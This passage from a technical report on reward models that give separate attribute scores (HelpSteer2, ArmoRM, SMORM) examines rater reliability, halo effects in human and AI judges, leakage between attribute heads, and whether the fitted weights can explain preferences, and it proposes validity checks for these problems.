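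Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that isn't random error. The weighted kappa for HelpSteer2 is a reasonable stand-in for the reliability of one annotator. It weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a disagreement between 0 and 4 counts 16 times as much as one between 3 and 4.

HelpSteer2 keeps three annotators per response, and an average of three ratings is more reliable than one. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings when each has reliability ρ:

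reliability of the average = n·ρ / (1 + (n − 1)·ρ)

For helpfulness, three annotators with a reliability of 0.791 each give 2.373 / 2.582 = 0.919. For coherence, 0.428 becomes 1.284 / 1.856 = 0.692. The corrected correlation between the two is then

0.498 / √(0.919 × 0.692) = 0.62

The same steps give the other rows of this table.

| Attribute | Reliability of one annotator | Reliability of three | Observed correlation with helpfulness | Corrected correlation |
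|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.793 | 0.920 | 0.943 | 1.03 |
| Coherence | 0.428 | 0.692 | 0.498 | 0.62 |
| Complexity | 0.427 | 0.691 | 0.181 | 0.23 |
| Verbosity | 0.548 | 0.784 | 0.060 | 0.07 |

Noise therefore hides much of the link between coherence and helpfulness. The figure for correctness is above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Ratings with these reliabilities and independent errors could correlate at 0.92 at most, but the observed correlation is 0.94.

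The likeliest culprit is the assumption that the errors are independent. The same person rates both attributes, and someone who is too generous about a response's helpfulness will probably be too generous about its correctness. We can estimate how strongly the errors must be linked by splitting each averaged rating into a part on which annotators agree and a part made up of their personal errors. If ρ is the correlation between the agreed parts and s is the correlation between the errors, then

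0.943 = 0.920·ρ + 0.080·s

Even if the agreed parts matched perfectly (ρ = 1), s would have to be about 0.3, so the personal errors are linked. But they are too small to explain much of the overlap, because ρ would still be 0.94 if annotators made exactly the same errors on both attributes (s = 1). Linked errors probably make the coherence figure a little too high. If s were also 0.3 for coherence and helpfulness, the corrected correlation would be about 0.57 instead of 0.62.

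The NVIDIA team filtered the data for agreement. It kept only the three annotators who agreed best, then dropped about 10% of the samples because the helpfulness ratings were still too far apart. The kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the initial collection to 0.71 after better guidelines and quality checks, and to 0.79 after the last filter. Annotators chosen because they agree will look more reliable than annotators chosen at random, so the true reliabilities are probably lower than those in the table. Lower reliabilities would push the corrected correlation further above 1. It comes to 1.07 with the kappas from before the last filter, although this calculation combines them with a correlation from after the filter.

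The correction also misses errors that annotators share, because it counts whatever they agree on as reliable signal. If a confident tone makes all three annotators overrate a response's accuracy, averaging their ratings would not remove the error.

### Errors that raters share

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people do make such mistakes. They gave language models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the responses. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

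The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the response sounded confident. They found more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without any instruction about tone, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers acknowledge that their own judgements aren't neutral, but it is hard to see why their checks would reverse the difference.

Another part of the study gives more direct evidence of a halo effect. Hosking and colleagues showed crowdworkers some responses that the same model had written for a different request. These responses deserve low marks for relevance but not for factual accuracy, because the instructions said to judge the facts regardless of the request. Yet crowdworkers marked them as less factual and more self-contradictory. The mismatch did not lower their marks for repetition or formatting, perhaps because anyone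 can easily see whether a response repeats itself. Hosking and colleagues suspect that annotators form a first impression, which then affects how they judge the details.

In the same experiments, different people judged the errors and the overall quality. When the researchers predicted overall quality from ten types of error, refusing to answer had the largest weight, and factual errors had a much smaller one. In HelpSteer2, where the same person rated both correctness and helpfulness, the two ratings are nearly interchangeable. The tasks and rating scales differ, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that much of the 0.94 correlation comes from asking one person both questions. People who rated only overall quality may not have checked the facts very closely.

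Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, worked examples and trained annotators could reduce the problem. HelpSteer2 had detailed guidelines and extensive checks, so its annotators may have done better than these crowdworkers. We can't tell from the agreement figures, because guidelines that taught every annotator the same bias would also raise agreement.

### Do AI raters show a halo effect?

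AI judges, which supplied many of ArmoRM's ratings, don't get tired, but they may well form an overall impression. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) tested for this with methods that education researchers developed for human examiners. Twelve models from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen scored 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam on five separate competencies.

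The raw scores on different competencies correlated strongly, at 0.48 to 0.79, but good writers tend to be good at several things. Sunkavalli therefore fitted a statistical model that predicts each score from the essay's overall quality, the judge's severity and the difficulty of the competency, then subtracted the prediction from the score to get a residual. Sunkavalli counts a positive correlation between a judge's residuals for two competencies as halo, because the three factors don't explain it. The average correlation between residuals was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 for two versions of Claude Sonnet to 0.49 for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite.

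It is much less clear whether AI judges are worse than people in this respect. Sunkavalli had committed in advance to a comparison with trained examiners who had scored two sets of American essays. The examiners' figures were close to zero on one set and 0.26 on the other, so AI judges appeared to be as bad as people or worse. But the people and the models had scored different essays on different criteria. Sunkavalli later had AI judges score the American essays under the same scheme as the examiners, and the result reversed:

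| Essay set | AI judges, median | AI judges, range | Two human examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

In this later check, no AI judge showed more halo than the worse of the two examiners. Sunkavalli considers the check the better estimate but the question unresolved, partly because the check was not planned in advance. The examiners' halo figures also rose from 0.00–0.26 when the model included only people to 0.36–0.59 when it included the AI judges. Halo figures from different studies therefore can't safely be compared, and Saal and colleagues' complaint about the statistics still applies.

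### Judging criteria together or one at a time

A developer can at least control whether an AI judge scores a response on every criterion in one request or on each criterion in a separate request. When Sunkavalli tried separate requests with six cheaper models, the median halo figure fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the figure was lower for five of the six.

Judging criteria together causes another problem, which *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls rubric interference. The verdict on one criterion changes depending on which other criteria are on the list. The researchers, from Peking University and Tencent, looked for it in four ways:

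- They compared the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on the same criterion in a full list.
- They compared verdicts from a short list with verdicts from a longer list that contained it.
- They shuffled the order of the criteria.
- They added irrelevant criteria from unrelated conversations.

The first comparison used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with a checklist of criteria for each. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict on 89% of the criteria whether it judged them alone or in a list, but all the verdicts stayed the same for only 36% of the responses. On FLASK, a general test with three criteria scored from 1 to 5, agreement was 70%. Random variation can't explain these differences, since the models' results matched at least 98% of the time when the same evaluation was repeated.

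These consistency figures show that a rating labelled "correctness" can depend on whether the judge was also asked about coherence. This interference isn't necessarily a halo effect, because a longer list might pull the verdicts together, push them apart or scramble them, and the figures don't show which. Training models to give the same verdicts in a list as they gave on single criteria raised Qwen3-32B's agreement from 72% to 88% on ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions, but didn't improve it on HealthBench.

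Separate requests should therefore give cleaner ratings, but they don't reliably bring AI judges closer to people. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the two methods for three AI judges on nine sets of human-labelled responses. Only 4 of the 27 differences in accuracy were statistically distinguishable from zero. Two of those four favoured judging everything together, by about 6 points each on a set of essays by English learners, and only these two remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. On HelpSteer2, Gemini 3.8 Flash did 4.5 points better with separate requests, but that difference was not significant after the correction.

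Mikhailov and colleagues found that separate requests made little difference on average when the judges gave only a verdict. When the judges also had to explain their verdicts, separate requests lowered agreement with human preferences for all twelve models tested.

This may be because an AI judge needs to see all the criteria to understand where one ends and the next begins, in which case separate requests make its ratings worse. Or the human ratings may contain a halo effect of their own, and a judge that considers each criterion alone scores lower because it doesn't reproduce that effect. Both could be true. The second is a serious worry for HelpSteer2. Rao and Callison-Burch warn that its labels partly reflect something other than the named criterion, citing the 0.94 correlation.

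Agreement among AI judges doesn't settle the matter either. On the same HelpSteer2 sample, four AI judges agreed with each other (average weighted kappa 0.66) much more than with the human ratings (0.31). The judges may detect something the annotators missed, or they may share a bias, as the crowdworkers did in favoring confident prose. Distinguishing these explanations would require responses whose correctness is known independently, for example because someone inserted a known error into a text and changed nothing else.

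## Does each attribute score measure only the attribute it is named after?

Even if annotators could keep helpfulness, correctness and coherence entirely separate in their ratings, the heads trained on those ratings might still blur them, because a head can match its ratings closely while using information unrelated to the attribute it is named after. Researchers who build image classifiers call this leakage, and had explained how it arises before reward models with attribute scores became common.

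### Leakage in concept bottleneck models

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) studies models that first predict named concepts and then predict the answer from those concepts alone. For a knee X-ray, one part of the model predicts whether there are bone spurs and other signs that a radiologist would look for, and another part predicts the severity of arthritis from those signs. A reward model with attribute scores has the same structure, with the attributes as the concepts and the total reward as the answer.

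There are three ways to train such a classifier. In independent training, the answer part learns from the true concept values. In sequential training, the concept part is trained first, and the answer part then learns from its predictions. In joint training, both parts learn at the same time, so a wrong answer also changes how the model predicts the concepts.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, built arthritis models that used only one of ten concepts. With joint training, the typical error in the predicted grade was between 0.44 and 0.50, depending on the concept. With the concept's true value instead, the error was between 0.59 and 0.80. A predicted concept can only do better than its true value if it also contains other information about the grade. The best single concept was also nearly as accurate as all ten together (0.42),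 so the jointly trained concepts had become close to predictions of the grade itself. With independent training, the errors ranged from 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as with the true values.

Leakage can occur even when the concept part of a model is not trained on the answer, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They took images of handwritten digits, removed every 4 and 5, and kept equal numbers of odd and even digits. They trained a network to output the probability that an image shows a 4 and the probability that it shows a 5. Then they froze that network and trained another to predict from these two probabilities whether the digit is odd or even.

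The true answers to "is it a 4?" and "is it a 5?" are "no" for every image, so a model using them to tell odd from even would be right 50% of the time. The model that used the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time. The probabilities vary between images because they depend on how far an image lies from the network's boundary for a "4", and that distance reflects the image's general appearance. The output for "4" had a correlation of −0.72 with the main axis along which the images differ, and that axis alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy.

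Attribute heads also produce finer-grained scores than annotators, who rate in whole numbers. A head might score two responses at 3.7 and 3.4 for helpfulness when people rated both 4. The full 0.3 difference enters the total reward, and the ratings can't be used to check where it came from.

### Defining and measuring leakage

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses information theory to distinguish sufficient representations from minimal ones. A representation of a concept is sufficient if it keeps all the information about that concept, and minimal if it contains only that information. Comparing a head's predictions with its ratings tests whether the head is sufficient, but the name "coherence score" suggests that it is also minimal.

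Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures of the excess. Both use mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The entropy H is the total uncertainty about a quantity. If c_i is the true value of concept i, ĉ_i is the predicted value and y is the answer, then

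concepts-task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ_i, y) − I(c_i, y)] / H(y))

This is the extra information that the predicted concept carries about the answer. Interconcept leakage is the extra information that two predicted concepts carry about each other:

interconcept leakage = max(0, I(ĉ_i, ĉ_j) / √(H(ĉ_i)·H(ĉ_j)) − I(c_i, c_j) / √(H(c_i)·H(c_j)))

In the digit experiment, the true concept values carry no information about whether a digit is odd or even. Answering an evenly balanced yes-or-no question with 69% accuracy requires at least 0.11 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for perfect accuracy, so the two predicted concepts together leak at least 0.11 bits.

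Parisini and colleagues also showed that accuracy reveals little about leakage. They trained two models on images of simple 3D shapes, and both predicted the concepts and the answer perfectly, to three decimal places. They then replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, which should make no difference if the predictions are already right. One model lost no accuracy, but the other ended up 67 percentage points below what a model trained on the true concepts could reach, so its answers must have depended on something in the predicted values other than the concepts.

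These measures are hard to compute for continuous scores. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) tested a related measure on synthetic data and found that its stability depended on the classifier used to estimate it. A leakage score near zero also doesn't show that a model's concepts explain its answers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports almost no leakage for one of four architectures, but that model predicts the answer directly from the image, not from its concepts.

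For a reward model, y is which of two responses people preferred. A helpfulness head leaks if its scores predict that preference better than the responses' true helpfulness does. Nobody can observe true helpfulness directly, only noisy ratings of it, and a good head could predict preference better than a noisy rating without leaking, by averaging out the annotators' random errors. A fair comparison would need ratings from many annotators per response.

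### How a head comes to repeat overall quality

ArmoRM's training carries a particular risk of leakage because its backbone had already learned the final answer, overall preference, before the attribute heads were fitted. Sequential training at least avoids this, since the concept part of a classifier never learns from the answer.

As a simplified example, suppose a response's helpfulness rating is q + a and its coherence rating is q + b, where q is its overall quality and a and b are the parts specific to each attribute. A well-written but useless response would have a positive b and a negative a. If q has a standard deviation of 1, a and b each have a standard deviation of 0.5, and all three are independent, the two ratings correlate at 1 / 1.25 = 0.80.

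Now suppose that preference training gave the backbone a precise feature for q, because q decides most preferences, but only a blurred feature for a, equal to a plus a random error with four times the variance of a. The feature for b is equally blurred. Least squares gives q a multiplier of 1. The best multiplier for the blurred feature is

Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(error)) = 0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.2

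A multiplier larger than 0.2 would add more error than information, so the helpfulness head computes q + 0.2·(a + error), and the coherence head does the same with b. Both heads discard most of what distinguishes their attributes, even though the fitting procedure worked as intended.

In this example, response A has q = 3, a = 1 and b = −1, and response B has q = 2.5, a = −0.5 and b = 0.5. Without the random errors, their ratings and scores are as follows.

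| Attribute | Rating of A | Rating of B | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Coherence | 2 | 3 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Annotators rated B a full point higher than A on coherence, but the coherence head scores A 0.2 higher than B. With any positive weights, the explanation would be that A won because it was more helpful and slightly more coherent, and the part about coherence would be false.

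Across many responses, each head's scores correlate at 0.92 with the ratings it learned from, so an ordinary accuracy check would not reveal the problem. But the scores correlate almost as well, at 0.87, with the ratings of the other attribute. The two heads' scores correlate with each other at 0.95, while the two attributes' ratings correlate at 0.80.

That last comparison suggests a quick check on a real model. Random errors in the ratings weaken the correlation between them, so even heads without leakage should correlate more strongly than the ratings do. For helpfulness and coherence in HelpSteer2, the heads should be compared with the corrected correlation of roughly 0.6 rather than the observed 0.50. A correlation of 0.9 between those two heads would be strong evidence of leakage, but 0.65 would not.

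The example applies to ArmoRM only to the extent that its features fail to distinguish the attributes. They may still distinguish them, because ArmoRM's backbone started out as a general language model, and training on preferences doesn't necessarily erase what such a model can represent about coherence or length. The NVIDIA team's reward model is less likely to have this problem because its backbone wasn't frozen, so training on the ratings could help its features distinguish the attributes.

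### Testing heads on pairs that differ in one attribute

Mahinpei and colleagues tested directly for leakage between concepts by checking how well each concept output predicted every concept. They generated data with three independent concepts and measured how often each output ranked a case with a given concept above a case without it. An output without leakage should score close to 100% for its own concept and 50% for the other two. In every model they trained, the outputs scored above 60% for the other concepts, even when the model was trained on labels for all three.

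They then left one concept out of the model. The other two outputs each ranked the missing concept correctly about 75% of the time. The model as a whole got 99.9% of its final rankings right, compared with 87.5% for a network that received only the true values of the two remaining concepts. The two outputs therefore carried information about the missing concept, even though they were named after other concepts.

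The same kind of test would work for a reward model:

1. Collect pairs of responses to the same prompt whose human ratings differ by at least 2 points on one attribute and by at most 1 point on each of the others.
2. Sort the pairs by the attribute on which they differ.
3. For every head and every group of pairs, count how often the head gives the higher score to the response that people rated higher on that group's attribute.

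The result is a table with a row for each head and a column for each group of pairs. The diagonal shows how well each head detects its own attribute, and the other cells show how strongly it responds to the other attributes. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske named the two requirements in 1959. A measure has convergent validity if it agrees with other measures of the same trait, and discriminant validity if it does not agree too closely with measures of different traits.

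We can calculate the table for the invented heads above by assuming that q, a, b and the errors follow normal distributions, and that the ratings in each pair differ by 2 points on one attribute and tie on the other.

| Head | Pairs that differ in helpfulness | Pairs that differ in coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 99% | 93% |
| Coherence | 93% | 99% |

In the pairs that differ in helpfulness, people rated both responses equally coherent, so a coherence head without leakage would favour the more helpful one half the time. This head favours it 93% of the time. The diagonal scores are so high that a developer who checked only those would conclude that the heads worked almost perfectly.

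In real data, if the other attributes can differ by up to 1 point, they will usually differ in the same direction as the attribute being tested, so even a perfect head would score above 50% outside the diagonal. The same table made with a held-out annotator's ratings instead of the head's scores would provide a baseline that accounts for this.

Choosing pairs by their ratings also tends to pick out annotators' mistakes. When someone rates two responses 2 points apart on helpfulness but equal on correctness, there is a good chance that one of the ratings is a mistake, in which case a head's score should differ from it. It would be better to select pairs using one annotator's ratings and score the heads against another's.

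Some attributes may have too few pairs. In HelpSteer2, a response's helpfulness and correctness ratings typically differ by only about 0.4 points, so few pairs can differ by 2 points on one and by 1 or less on the other. Helpfulness and coherence ratings typically differ by 1.1 points, so far more pairs can meet that condition.

ArmoRM's two helpfulness heads, one from HelpSteer's human ratings and one from UltraFeedback's GPT-4 ratings, offer an easier check. Campbell and Fiske's method compares correlations between measures that share a trait with correlations between measures that share only a source. For ArmoRM, the comparison could use these pairs of heads:

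| Heads | Same attribute | Same raters |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer helpfulness and UltraFeedback helpfulness | Yes | No |
| HelpSteer helpfulness and HelpSteer correctness | No | Yes |
| HelpSteer helpfulness and UltraFeedback honesty | No | No |

If "helpfulness" means something specific, the HelpSteer and UltraFeedback helpfulness heads should correlate more strongly with each other than HelpSteer helpfulness does with UltraFeedback honesty. Ideally, they would also correlate more strongly than HelpSteer's helpfulness and correctness heads do, although this is a hard test because the ratings for correctness and helpfulness overlap so much. If all three correlations were about the same, the heads would mostly be measuring one thing. The two helpfulness heads use the same frozen features and so are not independent measures, which makes disagreement between them more informative than agreement.

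Anyone with the model could run this check in an afternoon, since it requires no new ratings. But no one appears to have published a matrix of correlations among the trained heads of ArmoRM, or of any other reward model with attribute scores, or a table of results from the single-attribute pair test. Developers have published correlations among the ratings, but these describe how annotators rated responses, not how the heads score them.

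### Probing the features

In the closest published work, *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) test the backbone instead of the heads. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks covering harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they freeze a reward model and train a new linear classifier, called a probe, to predict a response's label from the model's feature vector. If the probe succeeds, the features must contain information about that label.

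The harmlessness labels come from the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF, and the labels for the other five attributes come from HelpSteer. Each task has about 9,800 to 14,700 training examples and about 1,000 test examples. In the easy version, Huo and colleagues merged the ratings into two classes, such as "helpful" for ratings of 3 and 4 and "unhelpful" for lower ratings. The hard version has three classes.

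This table shows easy-version accuracy for three models with the same 8-billion-parameter architecture. The first is a Llama 3 chat model not trained as a reward model. The second, FsfairX, is the single-score reward model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone.

| Task | Llama 3 chat model | FsfairX | ArmoRM | Always the commoner label (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 77.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 | 54.5 |
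| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 71.7 |
| Correctness | 61.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 74.5 |
| Coherence | 62.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 72.6 |
| Complexity | 87.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.9 |
| Verbosity | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 82.2 |
| Average | 71.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 | 74.4 |

Training on preferences raised accuracy on every task, which Huo and colleagues take as evidence that reward models capture these dimensions. But ArmoRM's results are nearly the same as FsfairX's, and identical on all six tasks in the hard version, because both models compute their scores from essentially the same features. A probe of those features shows only what information a head could use, so it can't distinguish a model with 19 named scores from a model with one unnamed score.

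The last column estimates the accuracy of giving every response the more common label, and the percentages look less impressive beside it. Many quite different models have exactly the same accuracy on a task, such as 90.9% on complexity or 82.2% on verbosity, most likely because their probes gave every response that label. This would also explain why the small reward model RM-Gemma-2B scores exactly 71.7% on both the easy and hard versions of the helpfulness task, which share the same "helpful" class. By this estimate, ArmoRM's features clearly beat a constant guess on harmlessness but not on any of the five HelpSteer attributes. The features may still contain information about those attributes. The probes learned from a more even mix of labels than the test set has, which lowers their accuracy even when they can tell good responses from bad, so accuracy alone can't show how much they learned.

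Huo and colleagues also found that probe accuracy predicts how much a chatbot improves when trained with a reward model. They trained ten reward models on 50,000 to 400,000 preference pairs and used each to train a copy of the same chatbot. For each dimension, they compared probe accuracy with how often the trained chatbot beat its starting version on that dimension, and all six correlations were above 0.8. On overall performance, MRMBench's correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.34 for RewardBench. This is good evidence that the benchmark is useful for choosing a reward model, but weaker evidence that the dimensions are separate, because reward models trained on more data were probably better at everything. To show that it measures coherence specifically, the coherence probe would need to predict gains in coherence better than the verbosity probe does.

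Another method from the same work comes closer to explaining individual rewards. It groups the feature vectors of rated responses into clusters for each dimension and measures how close a new response is to each cluster's centre. Huo and colleagues take a short distance to the harmlessness clusters as a sign that the reward relies on harmlessness. When they skipped training examples that were far from every cluster, the chatbot's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%, while skipping the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. The distances therefore give some indication of when a reward is trustworthy. But they measure how much a response resembles the rated examples, and a response can closely resemble examples about harm without its harmfulness affecting the reward.

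### Training attribute and preference heads together

More recent reward models have moved toward joint training, the arrangement that leaked most in the arthritis models. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced SMORM, which has one head for overall preference and a group of heads for attributes, all using the same features. Training minimizes the sum of the Bradley–Terry loss on preference pairs and the squared error on attribute ratings, so both kinds of data train the backbone.

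This made the attribute scores much better at picking preferred responses. A model with a 7-billion-parameter backbone, trained on 40,000 preference pairs and the HelpSteer2 ratings, reached 79.9% on RewardBench using the plain average of its attribute scores. The same design trained on ratings alone reached 66.0%. On RM-Bench, a harder test of the same kind, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 64.4%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem that links the two kinds of head. If r_s is the preference score and r_1 to r_K are the attribute scores, then for every response

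(r_1 + … + r_K) / K ≥ c·r_s − ε

where c and ε are constants. A high preference score therefore guarantees a certain minimum for the average attribute score. The theorem assumes that the feature vectors have limited length and that, taken together, the attribute ratings don't fall as the preference score rises. The proof also treats the preference head as if squared error had trained it, which simplifies the algebra.

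The proof works by splitting each attribute score into two parts:

r_k = β_k·r_s + e_k

The first part is a multiple of the preference score, and the remainder e_k is everything else. Any two linear heads on the same features allow a split like this, so the split alone doesn't show that attributes depend on preference; the size of each part matters. The constant c is the average of the β values, and ε limits how far the remainders can pull the average down.

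The remainders matter most for an explanation, because only they let an attribute score disagree with the overall preference. The theorem limits them only through ε, which may be large. It also covers only the average across attributes. With five attributes, c = 0.5 could mean that every β is 0.5, so that even the verbosity score rises with overall preference. It could also mean that the β values are 1, 1, 0.5, 0 and 0, so that complexity and verbosity don't depend on overall preference and two other attributes include it in full. The theorem is compatible with both independent attribute heads and heads that barely differ.

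The method's aims are more worrying than the theorem. Zhang and colleagues count it as an advantage that a strong preference head can guide the attribute heads without more attribute ratings. They also prove that joint training makes both kinds of head more accurate, and the proof relies on the heads being positively correlated. Attribute heads gain more from preference data when their attributes overlap more with overall preference.

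The improvement on RewardBench and RM-Bench could therefore mean that better features made each head a more accurate measure of its own attribute, or that each head's score now depends more on overall quality. Benchmarks that use only total scores can't distinguish the two, but the pair test could. The diagonal should rise while the other cells stay near their baseline if the heads became more accurate, whereas the whole table should rise if their scores depend more on overall quality.

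### When leakage helps

SMORM's results also raise the question of whether leakage is always bad. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that some leakage is necessary because a list of concepts almost never covers everything that matters for the answer. One test used photographs of 200 bird species but gave the models only 22 named concepts, far too few to tell the species apart. A model with almost no leakage identified 47.6% of the birds. Adding 500 unnamed values alongside the 22 concepts raised this to 73.3%.

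The larger model used the named concepts in much the same way as the smaller one. It predicted them almost as well, and correcting them still improved its guesses. For each species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted values, about the same as two copies of the smaller model trained from different random starting points (4.5). The overlap fell to 2.0 when training did not also penalize wrong answers given after someone had filled in the true concept values.

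The argument applies to reward models too. The five HelpSteer attributes leave out humour, safety and much else that people care about, so a total of those five scores would often fail to pick the response people prefer. Espinosa Zarlenga says that explanations based on an incomplete list are partial but still useful.

But Espinosa Zarlenga's defence covers only what the paper calls benign leakage, where the extra information sits in a separate part of the representation from the concept. An attribute head outputs a single number, so it has no separate part for extra information. If overall quality leaks into the helpfulness score, a reader can't tell how much of the 3.6 is helpfulness. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. Signs that the cancer has spread might be hidden in its score for "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrected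 the grade would then change the treatment for reasons unrelated to the grade.

Some classifiers, including a design that Havasi and colleagues published in 2022, avoid this by giving the extra information its own channel. ArmoRM's four general-quality scores happen to be similar, but because the team fitted each head separately, those scores did not keep overall quality out of the other 15.

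## Do the weights show which attribute decided a preference?

Even if every head measures the attribute it is named for, a misleading weight can make the explanation wrong. Weights are hardest to estimate when scores are closely correlated (collinearity), because the data can't reliably determine how much weight each score should get. In HelpSteer2, for example, helpfulness and correctness ratings correlate at 0.943, partly because the same people rated both.

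### Opposite weights, nearly the same ranking

The variance inflation factor measures how much collinearity blurs an estimated weight. For two scores with correlation r, it is

1 / (1 − r²)

At a correlation of 0.943, the estimated weight on helpfulness has nine times the variance it would have if the two scores were unrelated, so a developer would need about nine times as many examples to estimate it equally well. This calculation is exact for linear regression but only a rough guide for weights fitted with the Bradley–Terry formula. The heads' scores may also be more correlated than the ratings they learned from, and at a correlation of 0.99 the variance would be 50 times as large as with unrelated scores.

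Suppose a developer rescales both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then compares two invented models:

- The helpfulness-heavy model computes 0.9·helpfulness + 0.1·correctness.
- The correctness-heavy model computes 0.1·helpfulness + 0.9·correctness.

Each total has a variance of 0.9² + 0.1² + 2·0.9·0.1·0.943 = 0.990. The covariance between the totals is 2·0.9·0.1 + (0.9² + 0.1²)·0.943 = 0.953, so they correlate at 0.953 / 0.990 = 0.963. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the share of random pairs that both models rank the same way is

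1 − arccos(0.963) / π = 0.91

The other 9% of pairs could in principle show which model is right. But in most of them, both models give the two responses nearly equal scores, so people will choose almost at random.

The explanations differ far more than the rankings. In the invented comparison from the start of the report, A beat B with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The table adds a second set of weights and keeps every score the same.

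| Weights | From helpfulness | From correctness | A's lead | Chance that a judge picks A | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 62% | "Mainly for helpfulness" |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 63% | "Mainly for correctness" |

It would take thousands of judgements on pairs like this one to tell a 62% chance from a 63% chance.

Changing the weights hardly affects the rankings of responses like those in the data, but it can change how other responses rank. For example, a thorough and friendly answer built on a false premise might be one standard deviation above average on helpfulness and one below average on correctness. The helpfulness-heavy model gives it 0.8 and the correctness-heavy model gives it −0.8. Reinforcement learning pushes a chatbot towards whatever scores highest, including kinds of answers that were rare in the ratings, so a weight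 that the data could not determine may still affect what the chatbot learns.

### How NVIDIA chose its fixed weights

Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA used RewardBench to choose HelpSteer2's three weights, on helpfulness, correctness and coherence. Like any other fit to preferences, this search relied on which response won, so collinearity affects it too.

NVIDIA has also published weights for all five attributes. The page for *Llama3-70B-SteerLM-RM*, from the HelpSteer2 work, recommends the same three weights plus 0.55 on complexity and −0.4 on verbosity. A higher verbosity score therefore lowers this model's total under the five-weight formula but has no effect under the three-weight one. The page for the larger *Nemotron-4-340B-Reward*, trained on the same ratings, recommends a third set of weights.

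A large weight will also seldom decide a preference if its score hardly varies. The last two columns therefore multiply each weight by the standard deviation of that attribute's HelpSteer2 ratings, which shows how far a typical difference in the attribute moves the total.

| Attribute | Weight, 70B | Weight, 340B | Standard deviation of ratings | Typical effect, 70B | Typical effect, 340B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
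| Helpfulness | 0.65 | 0.30 | 1.27 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| Correctness | 0.80 | 0.74 | 1.27 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Complexity | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Verbosity | −0.40 | −0.33 | 0.76 | −0.30 | −0.25 |

In the 340B model, complexity has a larger weight than helpfulness, but helpfulness has a larger typical effect because its ratings vary almost twice as much. In the 70B model, coherence has more than half the weight of correctness but less than a third of its typical effect. These typical effects are approximate, since a head's scores usually vary somewhat less than the ratings it was trained on.

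The weight on helpfulness is less than half as large in the 340B model, while no other weight differs by more than 18%. Collinearity would lead us to expect this. Considering only helpfulness and correctness, the two sets of weights would rank about 98% of random pairs the same way, by the same calculation as above. The larger model's heads may also differ in accuracy, which would be a real reason to change the weights, but we can't tell from the published numbers whether the weights changed for that reason or by chance in the search.

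The weights also depend on what RewardBench contains. Its Reasoning category, a quarter of the overall score when Prior Sets is left out, compares correct with incorrect answers to maths and coding problems. That favours a large weight on correctness, however much correctness matters in everyday requests. A follow-up study, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), pointed out that three of the six subsets in the Chat Hard category treat GPT-4's judgements as the right answer. Weights tuned on RewardBench are therefore partly tuned to match GPT-4's judgements.

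In the same study, the NVIDIA team found that the weights may not be needed. They trained one version of a 70-billion-parameter model on all five attributes and another on only the helpfulness ratings. The helpfulness-only model scored 93.0 on RewardBench and the five-attribute model 92.4. The gap is too small to prove that either model is better, but it shows that the other four attributes did not improve the overall score. With only one attribute, every preference would be attributed entirely to helpfulness, which describes the model's arithmetic exactly but doesn't help a user understand why it preferred one response to another.

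### What a gating network's weights leave out

ArmoRM's gating network sets the attribute weights from the prompt without using the responses, so the weights can't show which attribute decided between two answers. Even the attribute with the largest weight contributes nothing to the preference if both answers get the same score on it.

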